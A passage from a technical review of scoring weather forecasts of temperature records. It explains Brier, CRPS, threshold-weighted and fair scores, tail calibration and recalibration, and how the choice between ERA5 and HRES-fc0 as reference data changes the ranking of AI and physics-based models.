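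The check cannot distinguish between the models on records. Isotonic regression assigns probability only to outcomes in the data used to fit it. Here those outcomes are from 2018 and 2019, which are part of the 1979–2019 baseline, so none of them exceeds the old record and every fitted distribution gives a new record a probability of zero. If the outcome is y and the old record is r, the score above the record is y − r when the record is broken and 0 otherwise, whatever the model forecast, so Pangu-Weather and HRES get identical scores.

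Results for records under the potential CRPS therefore depend entirely on fits made with hindsight, and each fit includes few records. A fit uses 702 forecasts for a single grid point, and in 2020 there was on average about one heat record per point. Where a point had several, they probably often came from the same hot spell. If a model's highest forecasts happen to fall on the record days, the fit can match the records almost perfectly.

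In *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) describe another flaw of the method on new data, which they found in wind forecasts. They looked up the probability that each forecast had given to values up to the actual outcome. For reliable forecasts these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they piled up at simple fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. This happens because each fitted probability is a count divided by the size of a pool, and many pool sizes produce the same simple fractions. Replacing each step in the distribution with a small bell curve removed most of the spikes and barely changed the average CRPS, from 0.4397 to 0.4395. Smoothing also gives some probability to values above the highest in the fitting data, and the amount depends on the width of the bell curves. They tuned the width at 250 randomly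 chosen grid points and used the median everywhere, without giving records any special weight.

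## Scoring probability forecasts of records

The potential CRPS converts single-valued forecasts into probabilities after the outcomes are known. An ensemble already gives probabilities when it is issued, so testers can score them without fitting.

### The Brier score

The simplest score covers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the temperature passes the old record. If the forecast chance is p, the Brier score is

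BS = (p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not. Lower is better for every score in this section. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that other authors flip the sign, so a reader should check which way a published score runs.

For example, a five-member ensemble might forecast 33, 34, 35, 36 and 38 °C where the old record is 35 °C. Two members exceed the record, so the forecast probability p of a new record is 0.4. The Brier score is 0.36 if the record is broken and 0.16 if it stands.

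If the true chance of a record is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only (p − q)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q, so the score is proper. On the earlier day with a 6.7% chance of a record, a forecast of 6.7% has an expected score of 0.062. A forecast of 100%, which was the best choice under records-only scoring, has an expected score of 0.933. But a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.067, only slightly worse than the 6.7% forecast. For rare events, even a large relative error in the probability changes the Brier score very little.

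Testers therefore usually report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total score to that of a reference forecast. A skill score of 0 means no improvement on the reference, and 1 means a perfect forecast. Wessel and colleagues sum the scores over all dates and land cells, weighted by cell area, before dividing. Dividing cell by cell would fail wherever the reference score is zero, which happens in any cell where no record was set and no ensemble member forecast one.

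### The CRPS

The Brier score treats a forecast of 36 °C and one of 46 °C alike if both pass the record. To take account of size, the continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast chance that the outcome is at most z, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The same score has a second form that is easier to compute for an ensemble:

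CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. This is the average distance of the members from the outcome, minus half their average distance from each other. If the day reaches 37 °C, the five members are on average 2.2 °C away from it, and half their average distance from each other is 0.96 °C, so the CRPS is 1.24 °C. For a single-value forecast the distance between members is zero, and the CRPS is just the absolute error.

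Since the CRPS is in degrees, places with very variable weather dominate an average over many places. Suppose a model has a CRPS of 0.5 °C in a tropical cell and 2 °C in a Siberian one, and a new version is 20% better in the tropics and 10% worse in Siberia. The average rises from 1.25 to 1.30 °C, so the new version looks worse. As a check, Wessel and colleagues also compute a scaled CRPS,

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

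Multiplying all temperatures by a constant adds the same amount to this score for every model, so the difference between two models' scores does not depend on how variable a place's temperatures are.

### Counting only what lies beyond the record

The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, puts a weight w(z) on each threshold:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

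For heat records, w(z) is 1 from the old record r upwards and 0 below it. In the five-member example, the forecast chance of staying at or below z changes only at the members, so the integral is a sum over three one-degree steps:

| Thresholds z | Forecast chance F(z) | Squared gap if 37 °C is observed | Squared gap if 34 °C is observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 36 °C | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 36 to 37 °C | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
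| 37 to 38 °C | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 1.04 | 0.24 |

The tester can get the same score by raising any member or outcome below the old record to the record, which replaces each value z with max(z, r), and then computing the ordinary CRPS. Thresholds below the record then add nothing, because F(z) and the outcome's step function are both zero there, and nothing changes above it. The members become 35, 35, 35, 36 and 38 °C. Their average distance from the outcome of 37 °C is 1.6 °C and half their average distance from each other is 0.56 °C, which gives 1.04 °C again. If the outcome is 34 °C, it becomes 35 °C, the average distance from it falls to 0.8 °C, and the score is 0.24 °C. For cold records, the tester instead lowers every value above the old record to the record.

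The score of 0.24 °C on a day without a record is the penalty for the members at 36 and 38 °C, and this penalty is how the score avoids the forecaster's dilemma. Adding 3 °C to every member improves the score from 1.04 to 0.64 °C on the day that reaches 37 °C, but worsens it from 0.24 to 2.24 °C on the day that reaches 34 °C. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the exaggeration improves the average score only if more than five in six such days reach 37 °C, and in that case the original ensemble was too cool.

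Like Taggart's score, the threshold-weighted CRPS does not measure forecast quality below the record, so it should be reported with the unweighted score. The true distribution has the best expected score, but so does every distribution that matches it above the record, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. This matters more in training, where a model could drift to absurd forecasts for ordinary days. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) therefore train on the CRPS plus γ times the threshold-weighted CRPS, which is equivalent to a weight of 1 below the threshold and 1 + γ above it.

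### Correcting for ensemble size

A small ensemble scores worse than a large one even when both come from the same perfect system, because chance affects its probabilities more. If m members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected Brier score and the expected CRPS are both (1 + 1/m) times those of the full distribution. The excess is 20% for 5 members, 2% for 50 and 1.6% for 64.

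Testers remove it by using fair scores. The fair CRPS excludes each member's zero distance from itself when averaging the distances between members, so the sum over all pairs is divided by m(m − 1) instead of m². In the example, this increases half the average distance between the raised members from 0.56 to 0.70 °C, which lowers the threshold-weighted CRPS to 0.90 °C if 37 °C is observed and to 0.10 °C if 34 °C is observed. Google's FGN, described earlier, is trained with the fair CRPS for an ensemble of two.

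The fair Brier score has a neat interpretation. If k of m members forecast a record and none occurs, it is

k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1)),

which is the chance that two different members, picked at random, are both wrong. Two different members are independent draws, so on average this equals the square of the chance that the full distribution gives to a record, which is its Brier score. In the example it is 0.10 without a record. With a record, three members are wrong and the score is 0.30.

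The correction matters more when the ensembles differ more in size. Wessel and colleagues compare ensembles of 50 to 64 members, for which the uncorrected scores would give the largest an advantage of only about 0.4%. Comparing 10 members with 50 would show a gap of nearly 8% between equally good systems. Fair scores estimate how good an ensemble would be with unlimited members, so they overstate the quality of the forecasts that users of a very small ensemble actually receive. For example, a single member that wrongly predicts a record adds no penalty under the fair Brier score.

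### Whether weighting helps

Lerch and colleagues repeated their simulation of the three forecasters, each of whom now issues a bell curve around the earlier single number. These are the average scores:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

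Scoring only the top outcomes again puts the extremist ahead. The threshold-weighted CRPS, with a threshold at the 95th percentile, ranks the perfect forecaster first and the extremist far behind. But it separates the perfect forecaster from one who knows nothing about the particular day much less clearly than the ordinary CRPS does. Replacing the sharp threshold with a weight that rises smoothly through it widened the gap, with scores of 0.053 for the perfect forecaster and 0.062 for the uninformed one.

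The weighted score does not generally make it easier to notice which of two models is better at extremes. Lerch and colleagues checked how often a standard significance test on the score difference picked the better of two forecasts. In one experiment they drew 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and compared two forecasts: a bell curve, whose tail is too light, and an equal mixture of the bell curve and the true distribution. The mixture has the better expected score under any proper score. As they raised the threshold of the weighted CRPS, however, the share of tests that correctly favoured the mixture fell towards zero, and the share that favoured the bell curve grew.

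A high threshold leaves few or no outcomes beyond it. If there are none, the forecast that gives the lowest probability to extremes gets the best score. For example, suppose the true chance of a record is 5% on each of 20 independent days, and one forecaster gives 5% every day while another gives 0%. If at least one record is set, the 5% forecaster has the better Brier score. If none is set, which has a probability of 36%, the 0% forecaster does. A test can have few or no records when it covers cold records in a warming climate, or any records in a small region over a single year.

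When the true distribution was a bell curve, a high threshold seemed to help the weighted score identify the better forecast. Lerch and colleagues suspect the same cause, because the better forecast in that experiment also had the lighter tail.

Theory explains part of the result. If one of two candidate distributions is the true one, the most powerful test uses the probabilities that each gave to all the outcomes, including ordinary ones. A test on the unweighted logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, has almost exactly this form. Weighting the score discards some of that evidence. The logarithmic score can rarely be used for weather models because raw ensembles have no density, but weighting the CRPS also discards evidence.

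The weighted score is still worth computing, because the ordinary CRPS, like the overall RMSE, barely reflects how well a model forecasts records. Testers should expect the weighted score to be noisier, though, and should check how many records it is based on.

### Tail calibration

Scores rank models, but a user also wants to know whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. To check this property, called calibration, testers usually plot a histogram of F(y), the probability that each forecast gave to values up to the actual outcome. The histogram should be flat if the forecasts are calibrated.

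A flat histogram can hide serious errors for extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, translated here into degrees, in which each day's temperature is equally likely to fall anywhere between 30 and 40 °C. The forecaster tosses a coin every day and forecasts an even spread from 20 to 40 °C after heads and from 30 to 50 °C after tails. The outcome always lands in the upper half of the forecast range after heads and in the lower half after tails, so over many days the histogram is flat. If the old record is 39 °C, the true chance of passing it is 10%, but the forecast chance is 5% after heads and 55% after tails. The average forecast chance is 30%, three times the true chance.

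Allen and colleagues define tail calibration through two checks. One concerns how often the threshold is passed. The occurrence ratio is

(number of records observed) / (sum of the forecast chances of a record over all cases).

If the forecast chances add up to 20 records and 30 occur, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecasts give records too little probability. In the coin example the ratio is one third.

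The other check concerns the size of the records that do occur. For each one, the tester computes

(F(y) − F(r)) / (1 − F(r)),

the position of the outcome y within the part of the forecast distribution that lies beyond the old record r. On the earlier day with a mean of 37 °C, a standard deviation of 2 °C and an old record of 40 °C, a temperature of 40.5 °C gives 0.40 and one of 42 °C gives 0.91. Over many records these values should again be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the records are larger than the forecasts implied, and the forecast tail is too light. In the coin example, the forecast after tails reaches 11 °C beyond the record while the temperature never gets more than 1 °C beyond it, so all the values after tails are below 0.1.

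Wessel and colleagues summarize this check by the largest gap between the observed distribution of the values and a uniform distribution. The check is less informative when there are few records. Shahroudi and Kull (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* that 20 exceedances leave about two per bar in a ten-bar histogram.

Neither check is enough alone. A forecaster who always forecasts half the true chance of a record, but the right distribution of sizes once a record falls, passes the check on sizes but has an occurrence ratio of 2. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who passes the occurrence check but fails the one on sizes, because the probabilities are right on average but unrelated to the conditions of the day. The expected number of extremes is correct, but the extremes are far larger than forecast because they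 occur on days when the forecaster expected nothing unusual.

The check on record sizes uses only cases in which a record occurred. Selecting cases by outcome can cause the forecaster's dilemma, but this check is safe for an honest forecaster because it also restricts the forecast distribution to values beyond the previous record. It can still mislead a developer who optimizes for it alone. When Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues penalized only errors in the sizes during training, the forecast sizes became better calibrated, but every other measure of the forecasts became much worse.

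Passing both checks doesn't make a forecast useful. The unconditional forecaster in the simulation above passes both by issuing the same long-run distribution every day, but it gives no warning of when a record is more likely. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping cases by something a forecaster could have known and repeating the checks within each group. If cases were grouped by soil moisture, for instance, the long-run distribution would predict too few records when the soil is dry and too many when it is wet.

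### A good score with a badly calibrated tail

The clearest real example is a study of rainfall forecasts by Allen and colleagues. They took ECMWF's one-day forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018 (81,548 cases) and compared two statistical corrections of the ensemble. Both turn the ensemble's mean and spread into a smooth distribution, but one uses the logistic distribution, which has a fairly light tail, and the other uses the GEV distribution. The logistic forecasts had a CRPS about 1% better than the GEV forecasts, and both were much better calibrated overall than the raw ensemble. Someone using these standard measures would have chosen the logistic version or judged the two equal.

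The logistic forecasts clearly failed both tail checks above 10 and 15 mm of rain, roughly the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, because their tails were too light. The GEV forecasts did far better, but the sizes of the exceedances differed detectably from those forecast above 5 mm, and their frequency differed slightly above 15 mm.

The CRPS misses such errors because so few cases involve the tail. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, also prove that the CRPS penalizes a forecast whose spread is too wide more than one whose spread is too narrow by the same factor. For the day with a true standard deviation of 2 °C, the expected CRPS is 1.13 °C for the true distribution, 1.22 °C if the forecast halves the spread and 1.31 °C if it doubles it. The narrow forecast therefore scores better than the wide one,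 although it puts the chance of passing 40 °C at about 0.1% when the true chance is 6.7%. The wide forecast puts it at 23%. For the threshold-weighted CRPS, the weight determines whether forecasts that are too wide or too narrow are penalized more.

This matters for models that train on the CRPS, and Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues looked at how to counter it. They corrected the UK Met Office's three-day wind forecasts at 124 stations with three statistical models, from a simple formula to a generative neural network. All three had tails that were too light beyond 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile, so extra flexibility did not cure the problem. They then retrained the models with additional terms in the loss. For the simple formula, with γ = 5, the changes relative to plain CRPS training were:

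| Term added to the CRPS | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration error | Tail calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on tail calibration error | 4.8% worse | 1.2% worse | 187% worse | 65% better |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.1% worse | 0.1% better | 14% worse | 45% better |

The direct penalty gave the best-calibrated tail, but the threshold-weighted CRPS achieved about two thirds of the improvement and barely worsened the score. The direct penalty worsened the threshold-weighted CRPS, so a model can become better calibrated for extremes and still do worse on the score that focuses on them. Testers therefore need to report both tail calibration and the threshold-weighted CRPS.

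### What no score can settle

An ensemble of 50 members can give a chance of 0% or 2% but nothing in between. If the true chance of a record is 0.1%, all 50 members stay below the old record 95% of the time, which gives a forecast of 0%. On the remaining days the forecast is at least 2%. The forecasts average 0.1% over many such days, although no single one is correct. Estimating a chance of 0.1% to within about half its value takes around 4,000 members. AI models make ensembles of this size more practical because they can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor.

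Even in a perfect ensemble of n members, 1/(n + 1) of outcomes lie above every member, or one in 51 for a 50-member ensemble. The share is higher among records because they are the highest outcomes. Some studies report this share of records as a miss rate, but it isn't a proper measure because a forecaster can always lower it by spreading the members too widely.

The tail check on sizes is also difficult, because often only one or two ensemble members lie beyond the record. Wessel and colleagues add a random element to the values so that the steps between members do not distort the result. The tester can instead fit a smooth curve to the ensemble, but the result then depends partly on the curve. When Allen and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the raw rain ensemble, tail calibration improved but overall calibration got worse.

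Proper scores have a deeper limit that would remain even with an infinite ensemble. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that for any proper score there are forecasts with a badly wrong far tail whose expected score is as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. Such a forecast can be made by mixing a very small share of a distribution with a heavier tail into the true one. For example, the margins of records might follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 °C, while the forecast is 99% that distribution and 1% an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 °C.

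| | True distribution | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected CRPS | 0.50000 °C | 0.50005 °C |
| Chance of a margin above 5 °C | 0.67% | 0.86% |
| Chance of a margin above 10 °C | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The scores differ by one part in 10,000, even though the forecast chance of a margin above 10 °C is wrong by a factor of nine. No realistic test set could detect that difference in score.

Asking forecasters to report the heaviness of the tail itself, such as the shape ξ of the GEV distribution, doesn't help either, because no score has its lowest expected value at the true shape for every distribution. Suppose a light-tailed distribution is mixed with a share λ of a heavy-tailed one. However small λ is, the mixture has the shape of the heavy-tailed part, because only that part matters far enough out. But the expected score under the mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores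 under its two parts. So for small enough λ, a score that favours the light shape for the light-tailed part also favours it for the mixture, where it is wrong. Allen and colleagues show that combining several proper scores does not avoid the problem.

A test can provide good evidence of whether a model gives the right chance of breaking the old record. It provides some evidence about forecasts of record margins that occur dozens of times in the test set, but almost none about margins larger than any in the data. Checks of tail calibration are limited by the same shortage of cases, although they at least show the direction of an error at thresholds where data exist.

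### Recalibrating forecasts for the events that matter

A forecaster can try to correct a badly calibrated tail afterwards. The standard method collects the values F(y) from past forecasts and relabels the percentiles until the histogram of these values is flat. This method changes nothing if the histogram is already flat, even if the tail is bad, as in the coin example.

Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, apply the correction separately to different ranges of the outcome. The method has three steps:

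1. Divide the possible outcomes into ranges, for example below and above a threshold.
2. Within each range, compare past outcomes with the part of the forecast distribution in that range, and relabel its percentiles. If only 5% of the outcomes fell below the forecast's 20th percentile, that point becomes the 5th percentile.
3. Rescale the total probability of each range so that, on average, it matches how often outcomes fell there.

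The test used hourly German electricity prices from 2019 and 2020. Prices can drop below zero when supply exceeds demand, and they did so in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. The corrections were refitted every week on the previous 182 days, so they used only past data.

| Correction | CRPS (euros per MWh) | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 |
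| Standard, all prices together | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 |
| Dependent on the forecast distribution | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.1290 |
| Separate for each price range | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 |

The separate correction cut the calibration error for negative prices by more than 90% and raised the CRPS by about 2%. The uncorrected forecasts predicted negative prices at nearly the right frequency but made them too severe, which a check on frequency alone would have missed.

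Shahroudi and Kull correct a forecast above one fixed threshold. They adjust the forecast probability of exceeding it, based on how often the threshold was exceeded when similar probabilities were forecast in the past. A forecast of 6.7%, for example, could become 10% if the threshold was exceeded on 10% of those occasions. They then correct the distribution of values above the threshold, but only partly, because there are few past exceedances to learn from. The relative probabilities of values below the threshold stay the same. On eight benchmark datasets, this improved calibration at the threshold but somewhat worsened proper scores and overall calibration.

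Neither team tested its method on weather records, where three difficulties are likely. First, both methods are fitted to past exceedances, and a single grid cell may have none in the fitting period. A forecaster would then have to pool many cells or correct above a lower threshold, such as the 99th percentile. Second, warming makes heat records more frequent each year, so a correction fitted on 2018 and 2019 may be out of date by 2022. Third, the correction rescales the probability that the forecast already gives to values beyond the record. If all 50 members lie below the record, that probability is zero, and the forecaster has to smooth the ensemble first.

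## How the reference data and the sample size change the result

The scores described so far are calculated as if the reference data were correct and each record were a separate piece of evidence. Neither assumption holds well for records, and the failure of either can change which model appears better.

### Two references, two sets of records

Wessel and colleagues counted the heat records of 2022 twice, once in ERA5 and once in HRES-fc0. Both times, they took the previous records from ERA5.

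| Source of the new values | Heat records in 2022 | Share that the other source confirms |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 622,799 | 51% |
| HRES-fc0 | 795,818 | 40% |
| Both at once | 317,268 | |

Many of the unmatched records have a counterpart in a nearby cell or day, so the two datasets often show the same heatwave but differ on where or when its edges fall. They agree more on milder heat. Above the 90th percentile of past values, 65% of the cases in ERA5 also appear in HRES-fc0, and 75% of those in HRES-fc0 also appear in ERA5.

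Two reference datasets can have similar totals for one kind of record and very different totals for another. In the 2020 data of Zhang and colleagues, HRES-fc0 has about 5% more heat records than ERA5 (170,136 against 162,751) but more than three times as many cold records (109,155 against 32,991).

Part of this comes from grid spacing, which is 31 km for ERA5 and 9 km for HRES-fc0. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), a study of a winter storm, says ECMWF's analysis should contain smaller and stronger features than ERA5 even after both are put on the same quarter-degree grid. The two datasets differ most over mountains and along coastlines, where HRES-fc0 has many more extremes. In those places, a 31 km cell averages a hot valley with the cool ridge above it, or mixes land with sea.

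Average offsets between the datasets also change the number of records. In 2022, average temperatures in HRES-fc0 were lower than in ERA5 across much of the tropics and of southern and eastern Asia, but higher in some Arctic and northern mid-latitude regions. Since the old record always comes from ERA5, any offset shifts the margin by the same amount. Suppose that temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C and that one case in 1,000 passes the old record. If the second dataset is 0.5 °C warmer, about 2.3 cases in 1,000 pass it. If it is 0.5 °C cooler, about 0.4 do. If half the cells had the warm offset and half the cool one, there would be about a third more records overall, even though the two datasets would have the same average temperature across all cells.

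Either dataset can also be wrong. *WeatherReal* (2024), a collection of station readings for testing weather models, describes a station in south-east Europe that reached 44.0 °C on 26 July 2023, while ERA5's maximum there was 31.6 °C. The underestimate was largest along the southern coasts, so the ERA5 value probably reflects the sea as well as the land. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports a fault in ERA5's near-surface temperatures, which heat records depend on. An AI model trained on ERA5 helped reveal the fault.

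### How the rankings move

The versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2 that forecast 2022 had extra training on HRES-fc0. Wessel and colleagues compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble under both references. They made the same comparison for 2020 with an earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5.

| AI model | Against HRES-fc0 | Against ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with extra training on HRES-fc0 | Better than the physics-based ensemble at every threshold | Better on records 84 hours ahead, but a worse Brier score on records 72 hours ahead |
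| GenCast, trained on ERA5 only | Worst of all the models | Clearly better than the physics-based ensemble, including on records |

The forecasts started at midnight UTC. The 72-hour forecasts are therefore for midnight UTC, when it is night over most land, and the 84-hour forecasts are for midday UTC.

Most of the AI models' deficit when scored against ERA5 comes from records that exist only in HRES-fc0. The models with extra training gave these records much higher probabilities than the physics-based ensemble did. These forecasts counted as hits against HRES-fc0 but as false alarms against ERA5. The models also lost most of their advantage over mountains, where they had learned detail in training that ERA5 smooths away.

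The score of a simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble also depended on its training data. The correction fits a bell curve for each cell from the ensemble's mean and spread. When fitted to HRES-fc0 and scored on ERA5, it had about the same overall CRPS as the uncorrected ensemble. When fitted to ERA5, it beat both newer AI models. So some apparent forecasting skill comes from learning how one dataset differs from another.

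The choice of reference data matters less for variables that depend less on local terrain. NeuralGCM, the hybrid model, scored better than the physics-based ensemble against both references for temperature at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km above sea level, but its lead was not statistically significant for records at that level. Biegert and colleagues also got broadly consistent results with ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis. Their coarse 1.5-degree grid probably misses much of the disagreement between the two datasets over mountains and coasts.

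### Should each model have its own reference?

Most studies score AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, built HRES-fc0 for this purpose. HRES forecasts start from ECMWF's analysis, so when scored against ERA5 they already have an error at hour zero. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a standard benchmark for weather models, does the same. It notes that the effect of this initial error fades at longer lead times for most variables but persists for near-surface temperature, probably because of a bias between the two datasets.

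This is a reasonable defence for average scores, but the custom has three drawbacks for records.

HRES has to predict a sharper field than the AI models do, which is harder, particularly for wind.

In the main test of Zhang and colleagues, the choice of record set gave HRES a milder target than the AI models. Records were identified in ERA5, but HRES was scored against HRES-fc0. Cases chosen because ERA5 was very high will tend to be a little lower in any other dataset. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that HRES-fc0 was slightly less extreme than ERA5 on the ERA5 records and more extreme on its own records.

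An analysis also shares errors with the model used to make it. If ECMWF's model is always too cool over a desert with few instruments, the analysis may be too cool as well, and HRES is not penalized for the same error. This helps HRES most at short lead times, when its advantage over the AI models was also largest.

The timing of observations favours the AI models instead. At 00 and 12 UTC, ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours after the nominal time, while HRES-fc0 uses them from up to three hours after. An AI model that starts from ERA5 at those times therefore benefits from six more hours of observations than HRES. The GraphCast paper avoided this mismatch by starting its forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC, when both datasets use observations from up to three hours after. Zhang and colleagues had AI forecasts only from 00 and 12 UTC, and they argue that HRES did better despite this disadvantage.

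The study's best answer to all these problems is a second test that scores every model against the same reference. On the records in HRES-fc0, HRES still had lower errors than the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Mismatched references therefore do not explain its lead on observed records, although the forecaster's dilemma may explain part of it. GraphCast is the more informative comparison in this test because it had extra training on HRES-fc0, while Pangu-Weather had none and so had not learned that dataset's offsets.

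The case for HRES-fc0 is stronger if a tester must choose one gridded reference. Wessel and colleagues prefer it for its newer model, finer grid and additional observations, and *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), which introduced the AI model Aurora, makes a similar argument. HRES-fc0 differs slightly from ECMWF's official analysis, which includes an extra step to blend in surface observations. According to WeatherBench 2, the difference should be small except in the first hours of a forecast, and mostly limited to surface temperature.

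### The check against weather stations

Scoring forecasts against station readings avoids the choice between the two grids. Wessel and colleagues did this with the 5,778 stations described earlier, each with its own 1979–2017 record, and found that the AI models with extra training again beat the physics-based ensemble.

| Measure, for heat records at stations | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | Physics-based ensemble |
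|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score, 72 hours ahead | 10% | 7% | |
| Improvement in Brier score, 84 hours ahead | 19% | 16% | |
| Records above every ensemble member | 50–52% | 50–52% | 62–63% |

This supports the ranking from HRES-fc0, but the check has limits. Even the AI ensembles missed half the station records completely, compared with 9–21% of the records in HRES-fc0. Much of the difference probably comes from comparing a point with the average of a grid cell, a mismatch that no raw global forecast can correct. The 30 km matching limit also leaves out some coastal and island stations, and stations are far denser in some countries than in others. Stations needed only 20 years of readings to be included, so some have short histories. By the 1/(n + 1) rule, a 20-year baseline gives a 4.8% chance of a new yearly record, against 2.5% for 39 years, so these stations will supply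 a disproportionate share of the records.

Errors against stations are larger for ordinary weather too. *MAUSAM* (2025) scored AI models during the South Asian monsoon and found errors 15–45% larger against 458 Indian stations than against ERA5. Two weeks ahead, they were about twice as large. Most models were closest to ERA5, their training data, while Aurora, trained on a mixture of sources, was closest to HRES. A model's error against its own training data is therefore a poor guide to its error at a particular town.

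### Correcting a score for errors in the reference

Another approach keeps an imperfect reference but adjusts the score for its errors. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that a proper score rewards good forecasts of the observations, which may not be good forecasts of the truth. Suppose the true chance of a record is 40%, but the reference misses 49% of true records and never shows a false one. It will show a record only 20.4% of the time. The ordinary Brier score is best for a forecast of 20.4%, so a forecaster who correctly says 40% scores worse.

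Ferro's correction needs two error rates. Let r₀ be the chance that the reference shows a record when none occurred, and r₁ the chance that it shows none when one did occur. For a forecast probability f and a reference value y of 1 (record) or 0 (no record), the corrected Brier score is

(f − y)² + r_y × [(f − y)² − (f − 1 + y)²] / (1 − r₀ − r₁),

where r_y is r₁ if y = 1 and r₀ if y = 0. The square bracket is the penalty for the outcome that the reference shows minus the penalty for the opposite outcome.

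Take a forecast of 0.4 and a reference that shows a record. The ordinary score is 0.6² = 0.36, and the penalty for the opposite outcome would be 0.4² = 0.16. If ERA5 is the truth and HRES-fc0 the reference, r₁ is 0.49, since HRES-fc0 misses 49% of ERA5's records. The chance of a false record in any one case is so small that r₀ can be set to zero here. The corrected score is

0.36 + 0.49 × (0.36 − 0.16) / 0.51 ≈ 0.55.

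The correction is right on average, although it looks too harsh for a single case. If a record truly occurred, the reference shows it 51% of the time, and the forecast scores 0.552. The other 49% of the time, the reference misses it, and the forecast scores 0.16. The average is 0.51 × 0.552 + 0.49 × 0.16 = 0.36, which is the score against the truth. Without the correction, the average would be 0.26, and the forecast would look better than it was.

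The same holds for any forecast and any error rates. Write P for the penalty under the true outcome, Q for the penalty under the opposite one, and c for 1 − r₀ − r₁. When a record truly occurred, the average corrected score is

(1 − r₁)[P + r₁(P − Q)/c] + r₁[Q + r₀(Q − P)/c]
= P − r₁(P − Q) + r₁(P − Q)(1 − r₁ − r₀)/c
= P.

Swapping r₀ and r₁ gives the proof for days without a record. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) uses this property to define a corrected score, whose average over the possible observations, given the truth, must equal the original score.

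False records have little effect on the penalty in any single case but a large effect on the total. HRES-fc0 shows 478,550 records that ERA5 does not, which is only about 0.2% of all cases. Without the correction, a forecaster who always gives a record a chance of zero gets a penalty of 1 for each record in HRES-fc0, or 795,818 in total. The correction raises each of these penalties to 1/0.51, about 1.96, which brings the total to 1.56 million. It also subtracts a tiny amount in each case without a record, and these deductions add up to 0.94 million. The result is about 0.62 million, the number of records in ERA5. Leaving out r₀ would have made the total two and a half times too large.

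A single corrected score can be negative, so only averages are meaningful, and these become noisier as c shrinks. Wessel and colleagues treat results as unreliable when c is below 0.05. Ferro's formula also assumes that, given the truth, the forecast is unrelated to the reference's errors. This assumption fails here because the AI models with extra training give high probabilities to exactly the records that appear only in HRES-fc0. Wessel and colleagues therefore use an extension that lets the error rates depend on the forecast probability, taken from *Uncertainties in the observational reference*, a study of seasonal forecasts by Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023). They estimate the rates for each month in ten bands of forecast probability. The extended score is still right on average, but it is no longer proper.

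With this correction, the AI models beat the physics-based ensemble whichever dataset Wessel and colleagues took as the truth. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when the error rates come from the same cases that are then scored, the corrected average in each band almost exactly equals the ordinary score against the assumed truth. With HRES-fc0 as the truth, the correction therefore reproduces the AI models' lead in the ordinary scores. With ERA5 as the truth, it should roughly reproduce the ordinary ERA5 scores, which favoured the physics-based ensemble on records 72 hours ahead. It did not, possibly because the error rates pool several lead times and so mix day with night. The station check is better evidence because it adds data from outside the two grids.

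### One heatwave, thousands of records

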